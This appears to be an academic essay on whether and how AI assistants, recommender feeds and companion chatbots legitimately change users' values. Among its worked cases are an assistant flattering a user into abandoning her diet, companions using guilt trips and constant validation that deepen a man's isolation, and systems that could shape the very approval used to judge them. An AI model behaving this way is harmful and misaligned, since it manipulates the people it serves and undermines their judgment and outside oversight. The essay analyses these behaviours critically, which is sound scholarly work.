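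Regret is better evidence of distortion, but it misses people who have changed so much that they are content with the result, as Alice was after her assistant soothed her into giving up her diet. The more completely an AI replaced someone's values, the less regret they might express. The main sample showed no distorted value judgments, which could therefore mean either that there was no distortion or that nobody noticed it. The researchers warn against treating this result as evidence that there was none.

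A mediation theorist would object that nobody has values untouched by technology. The definition could still work if a person's own values meant the principles they held before using the assistant. A randomized trial could then estimate the assistant's average effect on those principles, but it would not show which changes were inauthentic, because people also revise their principles when they learn something.

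In the experiments on decisions, Yang also treats something as the person's own, namely the instruction to cancel, and Rahman and colleagues do the same with the ranking before the conversation. In the ranking experiment, the researchers assigned the AI's recommendation without regard to anyone's values, so on average it could not have suited people better than the other rankings. Assigning recommendations at random can thus provide evidence that an AI steers people even when nobody knows what they really value. Any one participant might still be right to say that the AI's personalized arguments appealed to their real values and helped them see which stocks suited them.

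## Telling acceptable influence from manipulation

Experiments can show that an AI system changed someone, but judging whether the change was acceptable requires a standard. That standard can't forbid all influence, because people often use AI in order to change. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that chooses the order of math exercises, which would be useless if it had no effect on what students believe.

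Three cases show how the proposed standards differ. A math teacher gets a bored 12-year-old to enjoy proofs. A video feed turns a woman who joined for gardening tips into someone who scrolls for three hours a night. A companion chatbot, which acts as a friend or partner, talks with a lonely man every evening until he no longer wants friends, and he says he has never been happier. Most people would approve of the teacher and disapprove of the feed, but would probably disagree about the companion.

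| Standard | When influence is acceptable | Teacher | Feed | Companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent in advance | The person agreed to it beforehand | Mostly fails | Passes on paper | Passes in part |
| Endorsement afterwards | The person is glad of it later | Passes | Fails if she regrets it | Passes |
| Meta-preferences | It fits what the person wants to want | Depends on the pupil | Fails | Depends on when he answers |
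| Quality of the process | The person can understand, steer and stop it | Mostly passes | Mostly fails | Depends on the chatbot's conduct |
| Role-based norms | It is what someone in that role should do | Passes | No settled role | No settled role |

### Consent in advance and endorsement afterwards

The pupil never agreed to start enjoying proofs, and he couldn't have given informed consent because he didn't know what enjoying them was like. The woman did accept the platform's terms of service. If that counts as consent, the feed's influence passes a test of consent. But if consent requires knowing how an influence will change you, hardly any important influence passes, including the teacher's.

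Consent works better when someone asks for a specific change, such as a feed that gets them interested in mathematics. But they must be able to withdraw that consent. Otherwise, consent has the same defect as initial reward, which can lock people into wishes they would have outgrown.

By the test of whether people endorse an influence afterwards, the teacher's influence is rightly acceptable, since the pupil is glad of it. But the companion's influence passes too, and gladness like the lonely man's is not unusual. The young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) appreciated their AI partners' constant validation, which made them more confident and less anxious. The study also suggests that such accommodating partners can make the compromises of human relationships seem less worthwhile, so the validation that users are grateful for may also lead them to replace their friends with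 AI.

Sharma and colleagues relied partly on users' endorsement when they looked for distorted values in conversations with Claude. They told their classifier to distinguish distortion from legitimate development by signs such as a user later feeling "talked into" a moral position. The user also had to connect the discomfort to the AI, so the companion's contented user would not count as a case of distortion.

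### Preferences about preferences

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished an addict who wants a drug but wishes he didn't from one who is content to want it. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) use "meta-preferences" for wishes about what to want, and add "preference-change preferences" for wishes about how preferences form. For example, someone might want to like classical music but not want to acquire the taste through hypnosis.

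Many theories identify a person's best interests with their ideal preferences, formed with full information and time to reflect. Franklin and colleagues point out that trusting calm reflection is itself a meta-preference. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments, and a theory that ignores this assumes from the start that they are wrong. But Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

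Meta-preferences are most useful for the feed. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask users "how much time would you want to spend next month on Facebook?" and have its recommenders take the answer into account. If the woman answered 10 hours but spent 90, that would show the feed wasn't serving her wish. The company might prefer not to ask, since it profits from the extra 80 hours.

The teacher's case is less clear. The pupil may not want to become someone who likes math, because his friends would laugh at him, and by this standard the teacher should leave him alone. The companion's user wished a year ago that he wanted to go out more, but now he is content to want only the companion, so his answer depends on when he is asked.

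*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that meta-preferences can change but are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants to eat right now without changing their wish to be healthy, but a chronic illness can change that wish. This stability makes the woman's answer good evidence, at least in her first months on the feed. The stability helps less if a companion can affect someone as deeply as an illness does.

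In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. The other 82% would not necessarily accept such influence.

### Legitimate change and manipulation

Another approach is to judge a change by how it came about. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann proposes testing legitimacy by self-determination, the degree to which a person directs the change and can slow, stop or redirect it. Three people could all come to love jazz and still fare differently on this test. Someone who suspects that jazz is worth appreciating and goes to concerts until they love it passes. Someone who learns to love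 it in a cult, through drugs and indoctrination, fails, and someone whose feed fills up with jazz videos is in between.

Definitions of manipulation describe the processes that fail. Carroll and colleagues find four features in the existing definitions and a problem with each.

The first feature is an incentive to influence people, which a system has if influencing them earned it more reward in training. But the math program has such an incentive too, and an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance without one.

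Requiring intent would exclude such accidents. Carroll and colleagues count a system as having intent if people can understand it as planning how its behavior will affect some objective, but researchers haven't agreed on how to measure this. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests using the designers' intentions instead, or asking whether the harm was foreseeable, as courts do in negligence cases.

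The third feature, covertness, is the most popular. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective hidden from them. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it and coercion if they don't. But as *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points out, a guilt trip can be manipulative without being hidden. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that said they needed the user and made their love conditional on the user's investment. The users could see what these companions were saying, but some still felt responsible for comforting them. Openness may not offer much protection in general. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), labeling content as AI-generated hasn't proved effective at reducing manipulation.

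The last feature is harm, and identifying it requires a judgment about what is good for people. When a country makes organ donation the default, many more people are registered as donors, largely through inertia. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, while others would say bypassing people's deliberation harms them even if the result is good.

*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of research on robots that adapt to their users, combines several of these ideas. Influence can be acceptable if it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for informed refusal. The teacher roughly meets these conditions, since the pupil has to attend but can argue back. The feed doesn't meet them if it keeps the woman watching longer than she wants to. Whether the companion meets them depends on how it behaved, including what it said when the man mentioned going to a party.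 Taking this behavior into account is an advantage over endorsement, which approves of both a companion that discouraged him from going and one that wished him a good evening, if he is equally happy with both.

Process rules can also be too strict. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scores AI assistants on how well they support users' agency. It deducts 3 points for subtly steering users away from a stated value, and its examples include offering unsolicited counterarguments. But good teachers often offer them. Some people with AI companions want them too, since participants in *Large Language Lovers* (2026) counted being "called out" by a companion as a significant milestone in the relationship.

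### The norms of a role

A math teacher may tell a pupil that he is wasting his talent, but a waiter may not, because their roles differ. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should follow standards appropriate to their social roles instead of maximizing the satisfaction of someone's preferences. They still consider learned rewards adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people can easily weigh cost against quality. But an assistant that helps someone for years has to deal with changes in what the person wants.

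Some of these changes come from learning. If a person stops wanting a medicine after reading about its side effects, the assistant can aim at what they would want if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues contrast this with genuine value change, in which the new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones. Their examples include adaptive preferences, an idea they take from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. People's wants adjust to what is available, so someone who has never had the chance to study may sincerely not want to.

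The companion's user may have such a preference. He had no friends, and the companion made that bearable, so he stopped wanting them. More information might not change his mind, because he may already know what he is missing. His contentment is weak evidence that a life without friends suits him. But adaptation isn't always bad. People who lose a limb often adapt their ambitions too, and we wouldn't want them to stay miserable.

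Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a good assistant would not assume it knows a person's values for certain, and would leave hard choices to the person while helping them to be well informed. It would let their values grow through acceptable kinds of exploration and reflection without manipulating them, and it would respect other people. Developers already train models partly in this way, since raters in RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless rather than report what they personally want.

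Role-based norms handle the teacher best, because changing pupils is part of the job and societies have long argued over how teachers should do it. A feed's role is less clear. It could be compared to a newspaper editor, an entertainer or a casino owner, and we expect different things of each. The companion could be judged as a friend or a therapist. A good friend would eventually tell the man to get out more, and a good therapist would hope that he stopped needing therapy, so this companion has failed by either norm. The company could reply that its product is more like a pet, which we don't expect to do either of these things.

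The ideal of a good assistant also assumes the distinction it is meant to explain, because we can judge whether an assistant meets the ideal only if we already know which kinds of growth are acceptable and what counts as manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the norms, which would leave the question to an institution instead of the individual.

### Constructive Alignment

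Kanwal and Tran try to build several of these standards into a formal model. Unlike most technical researchers, they start from a position close to mediation theory. Their paper opens with the line "We shape our tools and thereafter our tools shape us," which they attribute to Marshall McLuhan. They cite Heidegger for the idea that tools direct attention toward some features of the world and away from others, and McLuhan for the idea that a medium shapes perception independently of its content.

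The Constructive Alignment model has three axioms. Preferences are layered, from passing wants to abstract values. They change with age, mood and circumstances. And people construct them through interaction, including with AI. The third axiom is stronger than the causal claim that AI changes what people want, because it means there is not always a finished preference to change.

Five variables describe the situation at each step $t$: the state of the world $x_t$, the person's preferences $\theta_t$, their beliefs about the world $b_t$, the AI's action $a_t$ and the interaction structure $m_t$, which is how the system presents information and options. Together they determine the probabilities of what comes next:

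$$\Pr(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1} \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

In the DR-MDP, $\theta$ also included beliefs and moods. Separating beliefs from preferences makes it possible to set rules about false beliefs. Separating $m_t$ from $a_t$ helps show who is responsible for an influence. Suggesting a burger is an action Alice's assistant has learned, whereas displaying photos of food before any nutritional facts is a choice the app's designers made.

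The system maximizes an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole trajectory $\tau$, subject to five constraints:

| Constraint | What it requires | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Little conflict between the layers of a person's preferences | $\sum_t \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$ |
| Reflective endorsement | Little dissatisfaction when the person looks back | $D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ |
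| Bounded influence | Preferences that stay near those under a baseline policy | $\sum_t \Delta_\theta(t) \le B$ and $\Delta_\theta(t) \le \delta_{\max}$ |
| Epistemic integrity | No expected increase in factual errors that affect preferences | $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1})] \le \mathcal{E}(b_t)$ |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Open options when the person's wants are unclear | None given |

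Here $D_{\text{coh}}$ measures conflict in the current situation $s_t$, $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures dissatisfaction, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures error. The factor $\gamma$ can give later conflict less weight, and $\varepsilon$, $B$ and $\delta_{\max}$ are limits that someone has to set. Kanwal and Tran call the constraints meta-preferences, a term from Franklin and colleagues. But in the model the constraints are rules about which policies a system may use, and a user could disagree with all five.

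Bounded influence compares the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$, using some measure of distance $d$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Suppose a tutoring program permanently raises a pupil's interest in math by 0.2 on some scale. That gap from the baseline counts against the budget at every step, so a total budget of 5 runs out after 25 steps. A brief craze that raised his interest just as much would use less of the budget than a lasting love of the subject. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline might be a human tutor. A program that affected pupils just as a good tutor does would then use none of the budget. In this example, whether the influence counts as acceptable depends almost entirely on the choice of baseline.

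Comparing averages can also hide influence. Suppose a feed is equally likely to push someone to the far left (−1) or the far right (+1), while the baseline leaves them in the center (0). Their expected position is 0 either way, so the formula gives an influence of zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence would avoid this because it compares the full range of possible outcomes.

### Where the separate person returns

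Constructive Alignment treats preferences as products of interaction, but it relies on something like a separate person in three places.

The goal is $R^\star(\tau)$, the person's "true experienced well-being", which the system estimates. It includes both objective flourishing and the satisfaction of preferences. Nobody can observe it directly, and Kanwal and Tran don't specify how to combine its two parts. It plays the same role as the chosen objective $U(\xi)$ in the DR-MDP, except that the word "true" suggests that a correct answer exists. If developers knew $R^\star$, they would hardly need the constraints, because harmful manipulation would already lower it.

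The baseline policy also reintroduces the idea of a person who would have developed without this influence. Like other baselines, it can be useful without revealing anyone's true self. Kanwal and Tran concede that comparing with no intervention doesn't work well when a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, because protecting the person's agency may then require changing those preferences.

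The model requires an independent judge, but endorsement comes from $\theta_T$, the person at the end, whom the system has helped to produce. As with final reward, a system can satisfy the constraint by changing the judge. Kanwal and Tran mention evaluating over a longer window instead, which would make this harder but not impossible.

Alice's case shows how the constraints work together. By soothing her worries about her health, the assistant reduced the conflict between what she valued and what she ate, which improved her inner coherence, and she endorsed the result. If the assistant never made her beliefs less accurate, it respected epistemic integrity, and if it was confident about what she wanted, the empowerment constraint barely restricted it. The remaining constraint, bounded influence, would rule out the assistant's behavior only if Alice would have kept to her diet under the baseline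 policy.

Kanwal and Tran present their model as a sketch and say the constraints are not uniquely correct. ParetoUD gives every possible self a veto, and they consider it too likely to recommend doing nothing. Their alternative permits more influence, but someone has to choose the baseline, the measures and the limits.

### The regress argument

Final Alice's endorsement is an example of a general difficulty, which can be set out as an argument:

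1. Some standards accept an influence if a state of the person approves of it, such as their consent, their later satisfaction or their meta-preferences.
2. A system that interacts with the person for long enough can change that state.
3. If the system produced the approval, the approval is not independent evidence that the influence was acceptable.
4. Relying on it therefore requires a further standard for whether the system changed that state in an acceptable way.
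5. If the further standard also depends on a state of the person, the system can change that state too.

So no standard located in the person can show by itself that an influence was acceptable.

The second premise shows that a system can change the approving state, but not that it has. The argument doesn't apply to consent given before the first use, because the system hasn't yet done anything. It may apply to consent to an upgrade a year later. If the woman still wishes after a month that she scrolled less, her wish probably predates the feed or comes from her dislike of it. The lonely man's contentment after years with his companion is much weaker evidence of a preference that the system didn't shape. The argument therefore becomes stronger the longer someone uses a system and the more of their life it affects.

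The third premise doesn't imply that the approval is worthless or mistaken. The math teacher also produced the pupil's approval, and the pupil may be right to be grateful. But his gratitude can't be the only reason for thinking the teacher did well.

Frankfurt thought that a person could end such a series by identifying decisively with one of their desires, which would make further questions about higher-order wishes pointless. This may explain how people stop deliberating, but it doesn't distinguish acceptable influence from manipulation, because a system could also bring about the decisive identification, just as a cult can leave a devoted member with no doubts.

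*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) describes the general problem that the criterion that authorizes a change can itself become a target of change. Developers can avoid this problem with some artificial systems by copying them, testing a modification on the copy and judging the result from the original's point of view. The lonely man can't be copied, so he can't judge from his current point of view how a year with the companion would change him. He could talk to people who have spent a year with one, but the year has changed them too.

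### Can anything stop the regress?

Process standards seem to escape the regress because they concern the system's conduct. The companion can't now change whether it threatened last March to stop loving the man. Rules against lies, threats, hidden aims and obstacles to leaving therefore stop the regress, and an outsider can check in a transcript whether the system followed many of them.

But a companion could follow all these rules and still make other people seem not worth the effort, just by always being available and agreeable. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) warns that constant deference may lead users to expect it from everyone. To cover such cases, a process standard must also require something of the person, as Ammann's does. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) similarly considers whether people have meaningful options, can leave and can still revise their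 ends. The lonely man can cancel his subscription today, but partly because of the companion, he can't imagine wanting to.

A period without the AI would test a user's freedom to leave it better than asking him would. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment before the 2018 US election in which people who lost access to Facebook reported greater well-being, though most of them had presumably been free to leave before.

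A second reply is that slow change is acceptable because it gives people time to notice and resist. Kanwal and Tran include a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits how far a person is from the baseline at any moment, however quickly they got there. Speed is also a poor guide to what is acceptable. A good argument can change someone's mind in a minute. If a companion reduced a man's wish for company by 1% a week, the wish would be 41% weaker after a year and 93% weaker after five, though he might never notice a difference from week to week.

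According to *Responsible Personalisation*, the risk of manipulation is greatest in long-term interactions, where personalized influence can accumulate. *Manipulation and the AI Act* makes a similar point about feeds. Scrolling instead of doing the laundry is trivial each time, but the scrolling may add up to years. The slow pace of this influence helps only if someone compares the person with how they were much earlier. A diary or a friend who visits once a year could make that comparison possible.

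The third reply is that other people can supply the standard. The lonely man's sister has never used the companion, so it hasn't shaped her view of him. Professions and governments can supply standards for many people at once. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes principles that people with different values would endorse after fair deliberation, so that no party simply imposes its views on the others.

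The process needs to be independent of both the company and the user. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) is a training framework under which each organization would define its own criteria for separating legitimate influence from manipulation and monitor its systems against them. This is better than having no criteria, but it would let the company that profits from the woman's scrolling decide how much is acceptable.

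Outsiders can also be wrong. The man's sister may simply dislike chatbots, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive. An outside standard can stop the regress without being good, so people still have to argue about whether it is right. They can give reasons that don't depend on the man's approval, such as what would happen to him if the company closed.

This reply works as long as the people who set the standard are reasonably independent of the system, even if they aren't free of all technological influence. But it weakens when nearly everyone uses the same system. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that AI can change what words such as "honesty" and "fairness" mean in practice, so that even new data about people's preferences may use the old concepts. If the man's sister, his doctor and the regulator all had companions of their own, they might sincerely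 agree that he had nothing to worry about.

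## What mediation theory offers in place of a separate principal

If technologies help to form everyone's standards, including those of sisters, doctors and regulators, there is little point in looking for a judge whom no technology has influenced. Mediation theorists never expected to find one, and instead ask how people can take an active part in the way technologies shape them and what designers can do to help.

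### Freedom as a relation to influence

Verbeek separates freedom from autonomy. Replying to his critics in the symposium that Selinger introduces, he defines autonomy as the absence of external influences, which no user of technology can have. Freedom, in his view, starts from those influences, and people gain it by understanding how a technology shapes their lives and getting actively involved in what it does to them. Expectant parents who are offered a scan can't avoid deciding whether to have it, but they can find out what it detects, choose which results they want to hear, and decide for themselves what to do about a bad one.

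The idea comes largely from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. In his last books, on sexuality in ancient Greece and Rome, he described people who did not expect to escape desire or custom but worked on their relation to both through practices such as diets and self-examination. Freedom in this sense is a skill that people can practice well or badly.

Peterson, the critic who compared technologies to mountains, also accuses Verbeek of Orwellian Newspeak for giving the word "freedom" a new meaning. Verbeek answers that he builds on Foucault and on Isaiah Berlin, who distinguished between being free from interference and being free to direct one's own life. Everyday usage partly supports him. A gambler who has blocked her own access to betting sites has fewer options, but many people would call her freer. Van de Poel rejects much of Verbeek's theory of agency but finds his account of freedom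 convincing.

Verbeek wants people to be able to change an influence as well as understand it. The woman who scrolls through her video feed for three hours a night may know exactly how the ranking works and still be unable to stop, so a notice explaining the algorithm would not be enough. By Verbeek's standard, she becomes freer when she can also change what the feed does to her, for example with a time limit that she can't dismiss at midnight.

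### Accompanying a technology

Verbeek wants philosophers to "accompany" technologies as they develop, working with designers, engineers and the public to anticipate how a product will shape its users and to help design that influence. One of his examples is a couch from the Dutch design firm Eternally Yours, which wanted to stop people from throwing away furniture long before it wore out. The velour cover has a stitched pattern that is invisible at first and appears with use, so that owners grow attached to the couch as it ages. The designers set out to change what owners want, and an objective that penalized all preference change would discourage such a design.

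Ihde doubts that designers can do this reliably, because people often use technologies in ways nobody intended. Verbeek agrees that the effects are unpredictable, but thinks designers can still make an educated guess. He argues that once they know a product will shape people, they have a responsibility to try.

The timing is also difficult. In 1980, David Collingridge described the dilemma that a new technology is easy to change while its effects are unknown, but hard to change by the time people know them. Kudina (2023), in *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology*, adds that the values people use to judge a technology may change along with it. Because of this, a committee could reject a companion chatbot today by a standard that most of its users would no longer hold in ten years, or approve one that people would later regret.

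### Google Glass and the meaning of privacy

In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) tried to detect such a change early. They studied how people gave new meanings to privacy in online discussions of Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and an internet connection that Google introduced in 2013. They proposed this approach as a modest, evidence-based way to anticipate a technology's moral effects. It avoids both speculating about the distant future and waiting until the effects arrive.

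Google had presented privacy as the wearer's control over their own data. That didn't help the people around the wearer, who couldn't tell whether the glasses were recording them on a date or in a locker room. In *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, van de Poel and Kudina (2022) explain that privacy remained relevant, even though some called Glass the end of it. People described privacy in terms of relations with others, such as the courtesy strangers show by ignoring each other, the freedom to build an identity, and the line between what others remember and what they forget.

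Online commenters aren't a representative sample, so the study shows which meanings people voiced but not how widely they held them. It also doesn't establish that Glass created the new meanings. People surely objected to strangers filming them in locker rooms before 2013, and Glass may only have given them a reason to say so. Even if that's true, an AI system trained on what people said about privacy in 2012 could have missed much of what mattered to them a year later.

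Kudina uses "moral hermeneutics" (hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation) for the process by which people interpret their values and their technologies in light of each other. Van de Poel and Kudina draw on the American philosopher John Dewey to explain how this process can change values. They treat values as tools for judging situations that people carry over from earlier experience and partly share. A new technology can create what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, in which people sense that something is wrong but can't yet say what. People then try the values they have, and reinterpret them if they don't fit.

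Van de Poel and Kudina call it value dynamism when the new interpretation applies only to the case at hand, and they consider Glass mainly an example of this. If the interpretation spreads to other cases, they call it value adaptation. For example, the internet made it easy to keep everything, and people then found that they could lose a job over an old photo. After many such disputes, a "right to be forgotten" became part of European law in 2014. The third possibility is value emergence, in which no existing value helps and people develop a new one. Their example is sustainability, a term from German forestry in 1713 that became a global value only in the late 20th century. They acknowledge that the categories overlap. British law has let people leave some criminal convictions behind since 1974, so the right to be forgotten may be an old value applied to a new problem.

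None of this settles whether a change is good. *Understanding value change* (2022) points out that normative accounts of value change are relatively independent of descriptive ones. Dewey's theory still provides a partial test. A solution has to change the situation that caused the unease, not just how people feel about it. The assistant that soothed Alice until she gave up her diet fails this test because it left her health problems in place and removed only her worry, which might have led her to look for a better solution. This is a more specific criticism of flattering chatbots than saying that they change what people want.

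The test still depends on someone judging whether a situation has improved, and van de Poel and Kudina accept that people's values may change as they judge. How much Alice's blood pressure should matter to her depends on her values, even though the blood pressure itself doesn't.

### Designing a companion chatbot

A developer who wanted to protect the lonely man from his companion chatbot could use a penalized objective, like the one Carroll and colleagues tested on recommender systems, that lowers the chatbot's reward for changing what he wants. A designer who followed Verbeek would start by asking how the chatbot might change what friendship and loneliness mean to the man. The designer would then make the chatbot's influence visible to him and give him ways to alter it.

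In *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) tested methods that would suit the second designer. Participants chatted for a month with a companion called Day, which kept hidden profiles of them and had programmed goals for the conversations. In interviews afterward, participants first reread their own chats and marked surprising moments. They then read anonymized excerpts from other people's chats, which helped them see what Day did with everyone. Finally, the researchers showed them Day's profiles, memories and goals.

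Of the 22 participants, 11 said that the chatbot, Day, had its own agenda. After seeing its goals, all of them saw the conversations differently, yet they kept using phrases such as "Day wanted depth". Knowing how Day worked changed how they understood the relationship, but did not make them feel they were relating to a machine.

A second study raises a harder problem for Verbeek. Day inferred 20 participants' values from their chats, and the participants compared its portrait with their own answers to a standard questionnaire. Five preferred Day's version, including one who realized she had misread some of the questions. But some participants found Day's written reasoning so persuasive that they immediately revised their view of themselves, and several noticed themselves doing it. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which the memory and personalization that make a companion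 supportive are used to persuade.

An explanation meant to help people understand an AI's influence can therefore influence them too. A company could even train a companion to explain itself in whatever way earns the most trust. The comparison with other people's chats seems safer in this respect, because it gives users evidence that wasn't written to persuade them.

The two designers would need different things and miss different problems:

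| | Penalized objective | Accompanying the technology |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer needs | A baseline and a measure of wants | Users' accounts of how the companion affects them |
| When the work takes place | Mainly in training | During design and throughout use |
| What the user has to know | Nothing | What the companion is trying to do |
| What the designer can miss | A change in what a value means | A slow change that nobody notices |
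| What happens to the incentive to influence | Training reduces it | It remains unless the designer also changes the training |

Suppose the man rates the importance of friendship at 8 out of 10 when he gets the companion, and again at 8 a year later, but by then he counts the companion as his best friend. A penalty based on changes in these ratings would be zero, though his idea of friendship has changed greatly. An interviewer who asked him to describe his friends would probably notice the change within a few minutes.

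But an interview doesn't give a training program anything to maximize. The designer could hold a workshop on loneliness every month while training continued to reward the companion for keeping the man at home. Combining the approaches would make more sense, with interviews to discover which changes matter and a penalty to keep the system from gaining by them. Writing that penalty, however, would require an estimate of what the man would otherwise have wanted, which Verbeek's approach doesn't need on its own.

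### Whom manipulation wrongs, and who can refuse

The main objection to mediation theory is that it leaves no clear victim of manipulation. Manipulating someone usually means getting around their judgment. If the man's judgment took shape together with the companion, it is unclear whose judgment the companion could have got around. His refusal would be as much a product of the relationship as his consent. The company might say in its defense that he and the companion had simply developed together.

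The mistake in this defense is confusing where a person's values come from with whose values they are. Children get many of their values from their parents, but their parents can still manipulate them. It is the man who eats alone, pays the subscription and would grieve if the company closed. Since Verbeek still distinguishes people from things, he can agree that the man is the one who is wronged.

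He does have to give up the simplest explanation, that the companion replaced the man's true values with false ones. His account of freedom suggests another, that a companion wrongs its user if it makes its influence harder for him to notice, understand or change. By this standard, hiding the goal of keeping him talking is wrong even if he would have chosen the same life anyway. Open guilt trips are also wrong if they make it harder for him to leave.

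It is less clear what refusing would achieve. The man can delete his companion, but if his old friends now prefer their own companions, they will still have less time for him. Verbeek's account covers the man's relation to a technology he himself uses. Refusing the wider change would take many people acting together, and probably a law.

A critic might also say that Verbeek has implicitly brought back the separate person. To understand the companion's influence and do something about it, the man needs a point of view that isn't just the outlook the companion has encouraged. Verbeek can accept this without accepting a purely human self, because people examine one influence with the help of other influences. Expecting parents can discuss a scan with a midwife or read a book about it, though technologies have shaped the midwife and the book too. The man could similarly talk to his sister about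 the companion.

So the proposal does need a separate standpoint, but it only has to be separate from the companion, which is what separability in authority requires. The arrangement fails if the man thinks about the companion only while talking to it. He might then sincerely report that he understood its influence and had chosen it freely, and a system could learn to encourage such reports. Freedom as Verbeek defines it would then be no easier to verify than endorsement.

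### Power and commercial interest

Even a perfect understanding of his companion wouldn't give the man any control over the company that trains it. Philosophers including David Kaplan, Andrew Feenberg and Mark Coeckelbergh have long accused postphenomenologists of overlooking this kind of problem. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (Longo and Kudina, 2026) reviews their criticism that postphenomenologists study one person with one device and pay too little attention to institutions, history and money. Kaplan warned that without political economy the approach risks being "naïve to power". For example, a sensitive description of how it feels to confide in a companion might never mention that the company earns more when its users stay lonely.

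Mykhailov (2025) gives the critics some support in *Editorial for the Topical Collection "Postphenomenology in the Age of AI"*. He writes that the relation between postphenomenology and regulation remains underexplored, and he calls the philosopher Galit Wellner's 2024 guide to AI regulation pioneering.

Longo and Kudina reply that private encounters with AI are already political. They draw on Hannah Arendt, who argued that politics depends on people appearing before one another and judging a world they share. Their example is people who ask a chatbot to describe them. Users enjoy feeling recognized at first, then notice mistakes or empty praise and start correcting the description. Many post the result online, where others compare it with their own. One Reddit user said that ChatGPT's flattering description fit basically everyone on the site. Over time, such exchanges create shared expectations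 about how to use a chatbot and how to present oneself.

They also reject the idea that the politics of an algorithm is hidden in its code. Ride-share drivers have worked out how to exploit Uber's surge pricing without ever seeing the algorithm. If the code were published, most people might still learn nothing from it about what is at stake for them.

The reply is good evidence that users aren't passive. It also shows where a standpoint outside the companion might come from, since the lonely man could learn from other users that the companion tells all of them they are uniquely easy to talk to. But the evidence consists largely of blog posts, forum threads and similar accounts by people who chose to share their experiences, and someone who has withdrawn from other people is less likely to post.

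The reply also leaves much of Kaplan's charge unanswered. It shows that private use has public meaning, but the critics also asked who profits and who decides. Drivers who outwit surge pricing still don't set their share of the fare. Verbeek has elsewhere used Foucault to argue that power is part of mediation and not a force outside it, which helps explain how a companion can have power over someone without threatening him. But his argument doesn't determine who should control the training objective. The formal models are clearer on this point because they at least require someone to write the objective down.

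Proponents of mediation theory can study business models as well. A designer who took seriously the task of accompanying a companion chatbot would have to ask whether the company would accept a change that made users need the chatbot less. If the company wouldn't, better interviews wouldn't help much.

### When a whole society's values change

The effects of personal assistants could add up across a society even if no company wanted to manipulate anyone. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a Google DeepMind paper from July 2026, explores this in a simulation of 1,000 people, each with their own AI assistant. A list of 60 numbers, $V$, represents a person's values. The assistant has an estimate of them, $M$. A third list, $E$, represents the values that would currently serve the person best in their society. Leaving out random variation and the influence of neighbors, the values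 and the estimate change at each step as follows:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad M \leftarrow M + \lambda(V - M)$$

Here $\alpha$ is how strongly the assistant pulls the person toward its estimate, $w$ is how quickly the person learns from society, and $\lambda$ is how quickly the assistant updates. The paper calls $\alpha$ "alignment strength", while noting that this use of the term is unusual and that $\alpha$ could be seen as a type of influence. The assistant holds people back, without trying to change them, because its estimate is based on what they used to value.

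The researchers let society's norms either drift slowly or jump suddenly. With drifting norms, stronger influence left people further behind and worse off by the model's measure. For one person facing steady drift, the researchers calculate how far behind the person ends up. Expressed in steps of drift, the lag is

$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}$$

With the paper's default values, $\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$ and $w = 0.05$, the person is 40 steps behind. Without the assistant's influence the lag would be 20 steps, and raising that influence to $\alpha = 0.4$ would make it 100. But the assistant's estimate stays $1/\lambda = 10$ steps behind the person, however strong its influence. In the model, people decide how much to use an assistant by how well it matches their values, so they have no reason to use it less as both fall behind. The paper calls this a trust trap. Sycophancy makes the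 trap harder to escape by hiding even the 10-step mismatch.

Sudden changes had similar effects. After one extreme jump in norms, people with weak assistants ($\alpha = 0.1$) recovered quickly, while those with strong ones ($\alpha = 0.5$) were still far from the new norms at the end of a 150-step run. The paper describes the second group as trapped, but its equations imply that they would eventually catch up if the norms stopped moving, so the lock-in in this case is a long delay.

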